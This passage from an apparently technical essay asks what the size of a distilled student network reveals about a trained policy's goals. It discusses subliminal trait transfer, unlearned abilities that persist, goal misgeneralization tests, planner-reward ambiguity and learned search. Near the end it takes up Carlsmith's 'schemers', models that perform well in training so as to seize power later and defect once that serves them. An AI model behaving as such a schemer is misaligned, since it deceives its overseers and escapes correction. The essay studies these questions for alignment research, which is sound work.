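which is never negative. Any input at all, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights or at right angles to them, and whatever else those weights do may come along. The argument fails if the two networks start far apart.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between two different models, OLMo and Qwen, in both directions and found no transfer. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of small experiments and did find some. They counted the students that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any control student did:

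| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise in probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is therefore possible without a shared initialization, but it's usually weak. Some of it may come only from how often each number appears in the teacher's sequences. Tang and colleagues replaced those sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and in the smallest models these still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect.

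Transfer between different models may be stronger when the data is ordinary text. *Imprinting* (2026) distilled task skills from versions of a 32-billion-parameter teacher that were either more or less willing to accept harm. All three student models tested with this teacher learned the task and also shifted in the teacher's direction.

### Abilities that stay behind

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found something close to the opposite. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the English-only model almost exactly.

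The difference appeared when Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model learned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where they wanted to remove the ability to multiply and divide.

The next experiment used standard "unlearning" methods, which train a model to stop showing an ability but leave much of it recoverable. When such a model was distilled into a new, randomly initialised network with the same architecture, the student did not show the ability either and was much slower to relearn it. The results were weaker when the unlearning itself had worked poorly, as with two methods that left the teacher with 62% and 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction.

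Lee and colleagues could also adjust how much of the suppressed capability carried over to the student. They mixed random noise into the suppressed model's weights before distilling, and the more noise they added, the better the student resisted relearning the capability. For the language task, the relationship was roughly linear.

Starting weights explain much of the contrast between the two findings. When student and teacher start from the same weights, agreement on one kind of data is some evidence that they are alike on other kinds. But a search for the smallest student normally trains new networks that are smaller than the teacher and so can't start from its weights. These students are closer to Lee and colleagues' randomly initialized ones. They may not learn anything the teacher doesn't show in the distillation states, so a student's small size doesn't limit how complex the teacher's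 suppressed abilities could be. It also isn't safe to assume that such a student lacks the teacher's other traits, because Tang and colleagues found some transfer, though weak, between models of different sizes.

### When agreement on training states is enough

Some arguments about simplicity don't require the student to match its teacher outside training. Someone who claims that training tends to find the simplest policy that earns a high reward needs to know how simple such a policy can be, and for that the student only has to earn the reward in training. A deterministic student that agrees with its teacher in every state the teacher can reach in training earns the same return there. How the student would respond to a moved coin doesn't matter for this argument, because the coin never moved during training.

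In the corridor, the one-parameter student proves that a one-parameter policy would have earned the full training reward, even if the teacher uses two weights to seek the coin. This refutes the claim that only a policy that tracks the coin could have scored so well.

The student doesn't have to match the teacher perfectly. If it errs in one of every thousand states it reaches, and each error lowers the score by at most 5 points, Ross and colleagues' bound limits the loss over 200 steps to 5 × 200 × 0.001 = 1 point.

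A policy with the wrong goal can come equally close to the best average return. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a policy that pursues a proxy goal gets the best possible return in all but a fraction α of the training levels, its average return is within α of the best, because it can lose at most 1 in each remaining level. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the proxy-goal policy.

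This reasoning shows that a simple policy was available, but not that training found it. Testing whether it did requires looking at what the teacher does in states where the simple policy and its alternatives choose different actions.

### Choosing test states on which rival objectives disagree

The levels to look for are those that Abdel Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing. On such a level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best return for the true goal by more than a set amount. In one of their mazes, a mouse must reach cheese that is usually in the top left corner. A level with the cheese in that corner doesn't show whether a policy's goal is the cheese or the corner, but most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

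A practical way to start is to list the features that always occur together in training and build states that separate each pair. In CoinRun these features include the coin, the end wall and the right-hand side of the level. One change may not separate them all. Moving the coin did not distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues also made the wall permeable.

The choice of test states matters as well as the choice of levels. Both corridor policies collect every coin if the agent starts in cell 1, so the test should start the agent to the right of the coin and record its first action. Choosing such states deliberately also takes far fewer states than random sampling. If two objectives require different actions in 2% of states, a random sample needs 149 states to have a 95% chance of including at least one where the actions differ.

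When nobody knows which features to separate, a program can search for the states. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that search for levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible one, and train the agent on them. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, while 1% was enough with the search methods. The most capable version, which could modify levels and was given the best possible return for each, worked even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In a maze with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best return from experience, because high scores in the distinguishing levels were too rare to give a good estimate.

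The same kind of search could compare a student with its teacher by looking for high disagreement instead of high regret. This would avoid estimating the best return, because the teacher can label any state the search produces.

Armstrong and colleagues used a program to generate the rival objectives too. Their proprietary algorithm took images from 50 new levels, without any reward information, and produced two reward functions that both fitted the training data. One in effect rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%.

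The first step is to run the teacher on these states, because its actions show which of the rival rules it follows, if any. Some of the states can then be added to the distillation data, and the rest can serve as a test. Agreement on the test states needs its own score, because errors there would barely change an average dominated by ordinary states. In the corridor, a student of the coin-seeking teacher now needs two parameters to pass, while one is still enough for a student of the teacher that always goes right.

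## What a small student says about the policy's objective

If a student agrees with its teacher on every possible state, including those where rival objectives require different actions, it is a complete description of the teacher's policy π. The student's length in bits, plus the length of the code that runs it, is then an upper bound on K(π), the length of the shortest program that computes the policy. A policy with a short description need not have a simple objective, because the policy depends on both the objective and the method of pursuing it, and the student's size measures only their combined result.

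### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a policy π as a pair made up of a planner p and a reward R. The reward gives a number to every action in every state. The planner turns any reward into a policy, and it includes the agent's mistakes and its knowledge of the environment. The pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. The paper is about whether a machine could infer people's preferences from their behaviour, but the definitions also work for a trained network.

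A chess network shows how different two compatible pairs can be. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to predict the chess program Stockfish 16's estimate of each legal move's chance of winning, then play the move with the highest prediction. In one game, a network with 9 million parameters chose a move that forced checkmate in five moves over one that forced it in three, because both fell into its top category for win probability.

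Two different pairs of planner and reward produce exactly the same moves as this policy. In one, a flawed planner gets a reward of 1 for winning. In the other, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and that reward is the network's own prediction. The first reward takes a single line to write down, while the second takes 9 million parameters.

### What the student's size allows

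To compute π, a program can contain the shortest program for p, the shortest program for R, and an instruction to apply one to the other. Therefore

K(π) ≤ K(p) + K(R) + c,

where c is the length of the instruction and depends only on the programming language. (This assumes that each program marks its own end. Otherwise the sum needs a small extra term.)

Suppose a student gives an upper bound of 10,000 bits on K(π). This puts no upper limit on K(R). If the planner maximises total reward, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the policy, and that number could have a million random digits, or about 3.3 million bits. Counting only the simplest of the rewards that rank outcomes the same way would exclude this case. But a planner may also ignore some or all of its reward, and the ignored part can be arbitrarily complex.

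The student doesn't give a lower limit either. Rearranging the inequality gives

K(R) ≥ K(π) − K(p) − c.

The student establishes only that K(π) is at most 10,000 bits, which gives no lower bound on the length of the reward. K(π) could be 500 bits, and the inequality could then hold even if the reward had almost no length. A lower bound on the reward would require a lower bound on K(π). If K(π) were at least 8,000 bits and K(p) at most 3,000, for example, the reward would need at least 5,000 bits, less the constant.

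Lower bounds on K(π) are hard to get by any method. Gregory Chaitin showed that a consistent system of axioms can't prove that any particular object has a complexity above some fixed limit. The lower bounds on network size in the section on proofs don't help, because a policy that needs an enormous network may still be computed by a short, slow program.

### Pairs that fit any policy

For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, namely the one that returns π whatever reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann use this planner in one of three "degenerate" pairs, which are compatible with every policy but reveal nothing about what the agent is trying to achieve:

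| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Returns π for every reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π would take, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π would take, 0 for any other |

Preferring simple explanations (Occam's razor) does little to exclude these pairs, because each consists of a program for π and a few extra lines. No compatible pair can be much shorter than π, since applying p to R produces π. If it takes at most 200 bits of extra code to produce π from a compatible pair, or a degenerate pair from π, then every compatible pair needs at least K(π) − 200 bits and each degenerate pair needs at most K(π) + 200. The degenerate pairs are therefore within 400 bits of the shortest possible pair, however long the policy is.

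Armstrong and Mindermann show that other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time doesn't help, because the planner that ignores its reward takes no longer than π. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but one can then use the first pair in some states and the second in the rest.

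Even if a planner p and reward R are the right pair for the policy π, another pair produces the same policy from the opposite reward. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. In the corridor example, an agent that maximises a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the coin behaves the same as one that minimises a reward of +1 per step. The two descriptions differ by a few symbols, but a new agent built to maximise the second reward would avoid the coin for as long as possible.

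Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires "normative assumptions", such as a view of which choices count as mistakes, and that behaviour alone can't supply them.

### Whether the shortest description could be the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair a person would consider reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones. Their main reason is that it has to specify every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

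One objection to this conjecture is that even if the reasonable pair is complicated, it may still be the shortest way to generate the policy. People do plan, so the shortest program for their behaviour might consist of their actual planner and reward. Each degenerate pair would then contain that program plus some extra code, so Occam's razor would be enough to pick out the reasonable pair.

The usual reply is that the reasonable pair determines both the policy and how much reward the agent loses through its mistakes in every state, whereas under the degenerate pairs that loss is zero or constant. The policy and the losses are both complicated, so a program that specifies both should be longer than one that specifies only the policy, unless the losses are easy to compute from the policy. Nobody has found a short way to compute people's mistakes from their behaviour.

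The objection's logic is sound. If the shortest program for the policy already works by applying p to R, then p, R and the mistakes can be read from it with almost no extra information. The failure to find a short method is weak evidence against this, because nobody has the shortest program for human behaviour either. So the conjecture remains open.

But the objection doesn't deal well with the negated twin. A double negative makes a description a few symbols longer, but which description contains it depends on the language. Control engineers often write planners that minimise a cost, and in a language with minimisation built in, the twin may be the shorter description. A strict preference for brevity could then choose between opposite goals because of a programming convention.

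Another part of the objection is a comparison with physics, where Occam's razor helps scientists separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, although degenerate combinations exist there too. The reply is that physicists mainly want to predict events, whereas someone who could predict every action of an agent would still have to decide which part of its behaviour to call the reward. Likewise, a student that agrees with its teacher on every state predicts every action correctly but leaves the reward undetermined.

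Even if Occam's razor is sufficient, it applies to the shortest possible program. A distilled student is only the shortest description that a particular search found within one family of models, so we can't use it to determine which pair is simplest.

### Search as a compressed policy

Another argument links short descriptions to objectives through the way a policy works internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Saying that the cap's objective is to behave like a bottle cap just gives it the reward from the second degenerate pair.

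Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favour compressed policies, and that a search procedure can be a very compressed form of a complicated policy. In their maze example, a list of turns gets longer as the maze does. With 5,000 junctions and two choices at each, the list takes 5,000 bits. A standard search that finds a path through any maze fits in about 120 characters of Python, or roughly 1,000 bits. If training strongly favours short programs, it might produce a general maze solver even when it uses only one maze.

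Even if this is right, there are several problems with inferring search, and so an explicit objective, from a very small student.

A policy with a short description doesn't necessarily use search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In a maze whose walls are all connected to the outer wall, an agent can reach the exit by keeping one hand on the wall, without comparing any plans.

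How size is measured also matters. A program can repeat a search step a million times with one loop, but an ordinary feedforward network needs new layers for every repetition unless its layers share weights. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour learned search and a penalty on running time to disfavour it. They also conjecture, speculatively, that the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem never performs a search. If something similar holds for feedforward networks, the smallest student of that kind wouldn't search, even when the shortest program does.

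Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its outputs, and distillation copies only outputs. A teacher that searches can have a student that doesn't, and vice versa. The student's size is evidence about how the policy can be implemented, but not about how the teacher implements it.

### Storing the results of a search or running it

Chess gives a rough idea of how much search can save. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They distilled the resulting 15 billion evaluations into networks with no built-in search, then ran a tournament that also included AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The table gives the players' Elo ratings. A player rated 400 Elo higher than its opponent should score about 10 of every 11 game points.

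| Player | Parameters | Built-in search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small student | 9 million | No | 2,025 |
| Medium student | 136 million | No | 2,259 |
| Large student | 270 million | No | 2,299 |
| Stockfish, the teacher | Not given | Yes | 2,711 |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | 27.6 million | No | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 27.6 million | Yes | 2,470 |

Making the student 30 times larger added 274 Elo points but still left it 412 below its teacher. Adding search to AlphaZero gained 478 points without any new weights. Ruoss and colleagues warn that comparisons between engines are unreliable, since AlphaZero was trained differently and sees the earlier moves of the game. But comparing AlphaZero with and without search avoids most of these problems.

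The large student can solve positions it wasn't trained on. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like search. The large student reached grandmaster level against humans in fast online games, but that result doesn't show whether it searches internally.

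Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same, since extra layers might let a network carry out more steps of a search. The student chose Stockfish's best move in 51.5% of test positions with 2 layers and 61.6% with 16, with no further gain at 32. The trend is uneven, since the 4-layer student scored only 44.3%. The overall improvement with more layers fits the idea of an internal search, but it also fits any other calculation that needs several steps.

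*Beyond A\** (2024) compares two kinds of network on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. One kind outputs only a solution, and the other is trained to write out the steps of a search algorithm first. A solution-only network with 747 million parameters did slightly worse on average than a search-writing network with 175 million, though the smaller network's output was much longer.

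All the chess players are meant to win, and all the Sokoban networks are meant to solve the puzzle. The differences in size therefore reflect how much work each system does in advance and how much while playing, rather than how complicated its objective is.

How a student's size grows with the number of mazes may be more informative than any single size. With 1,000 mazes of 5,000 turns each, a student that stores every path needs 5 million bits, while one that searches still needs about 1,000 bits. If the smallest sufficient student barely grows as the test covers more mazes, it isn't storing paths, though it could be following a rule such as keeping one hand on the wall instead of searching.

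### How many parameters a goal takes

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith examines the argument that training favours "schemers", models that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, because their goals can be simpler. Simplicity here could mean the length of the code if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, or it could mean "parameter simplicity", the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers the second meaning because it needs no arbitrary choice of language and because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

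The argument for schemers often relies on a simple model in which the candidate networks share their world knowledge and optimisation procedure and differ only in a "goal slot". Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average.

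But the real saving is much smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to perform well in training. The goal slot only has to point to a concept that the network already has. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits can identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

A search over student sizes cannot detect a difference that small. In the earlier language-model example, a 1% error in the loss shifted the predicted student size by roughly 50 million parameters, which is a million times larger.

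Carlsmith also doubts that real networks have a separate goal slot. If a network's pursuit of goals is "messy", different goals may require different kinds of reasoning. A schemer, for instance, has to work out when to behave well and when to defect, which may take extra parameters. The students of two messy networks with different goals could differ in size by more than 50 parameters, but the difference would reflect the networks' reasoning as well as their goals.

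If a student encodes a goal in its weights, the goal can't take up more parameters than the student has, so the drone controller with 2,084 parameters can use at most 2,084 to represent a goal. In bits, K(R) is at most the student's description length plus the length of the instructions for finding and reading the goal. This bound applies only to a reward encoded in the student's own weights, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that the student puts no upper limit on K(R). The student may not contain such a reward, and the teacher may represent its goal differently.

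### Assumptions that would connect size to goals

The student's size is more informative if the planner is fixed, for example if we know that the agent maximises total reward exactly. A reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else is then always compatible with the policy, and it is only slightly longer than π. So if the student is 10,000 bits long, some reward of about 10,000 bits explains the behaviour. The agent's actual reward could be far shorter, like the one-line reward for winning at chess, or longer.

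Even if we know the planner, we can't use student size to rank two goals by complexity. The smallest known student might take 5,000 bits for one agent and 8,000 for another, but both figures are upper bounds, and a better search might reverse their order. Even the true minimum sizes could be misleading, since a simple reward can require a very large network, as in the problem with thousands of pieces.

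Using the same architecture, training budget and test states for both agents removes some of these differences, but the environment still affects how hard each goal is to pursue. For example, suppose two agents move one step at a time on a 10 × 10 grid, each taking a shortest path to its own target. One target is the top right corner, and the other is the cell in column 5, row 5. Specifying either reward takes only 7 bits, enough to identify the target cell.

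The agent with the corner target can move right until it reaches column 10 and then move up, which a decision tree can do with one test. The other agent may start on any side of its target, so it needs all four directions. A tree with four different actions has at least four leaves and so at least three tests. Three are enough to check whether the agent is left of column 5, right of column 5, and below row 5. The second student has three times as many tests, although the two goals are equally simple and the planner, the environment and the family of students are the same.

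No published experiment seems to have compared the smallest students that reproduce agents differing only in their goals. Spigler varied the student's size, but the teachers played different games or controlled different robots. The *Imprinting* experiments from the previous section used versions of one teacher with different attitudes to harm, but measured which traits the students picked up, not how small a student could be.

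Such an experiment could start with agents whose planner and reward are both known. Researchers could write one planning program, give it many rewards of different lengths in the same grid world, and distill each resulting policy into networks of many sizes. The test states would have to include those where the goals require different actions. For each reward length, the targets should be spread over the whole grid, so that a goal doesn't seem simple only because its target is in an easy corner. If student size rose with reward length by more than it varied between targets and random seeds, student size would carry some information about goals, at least for that planner and grid. Repeating the test with a second planner would show whether the relationship still holds. It would have to hold across planners before anyone could apply it to a trained policy whose planner is unknown.
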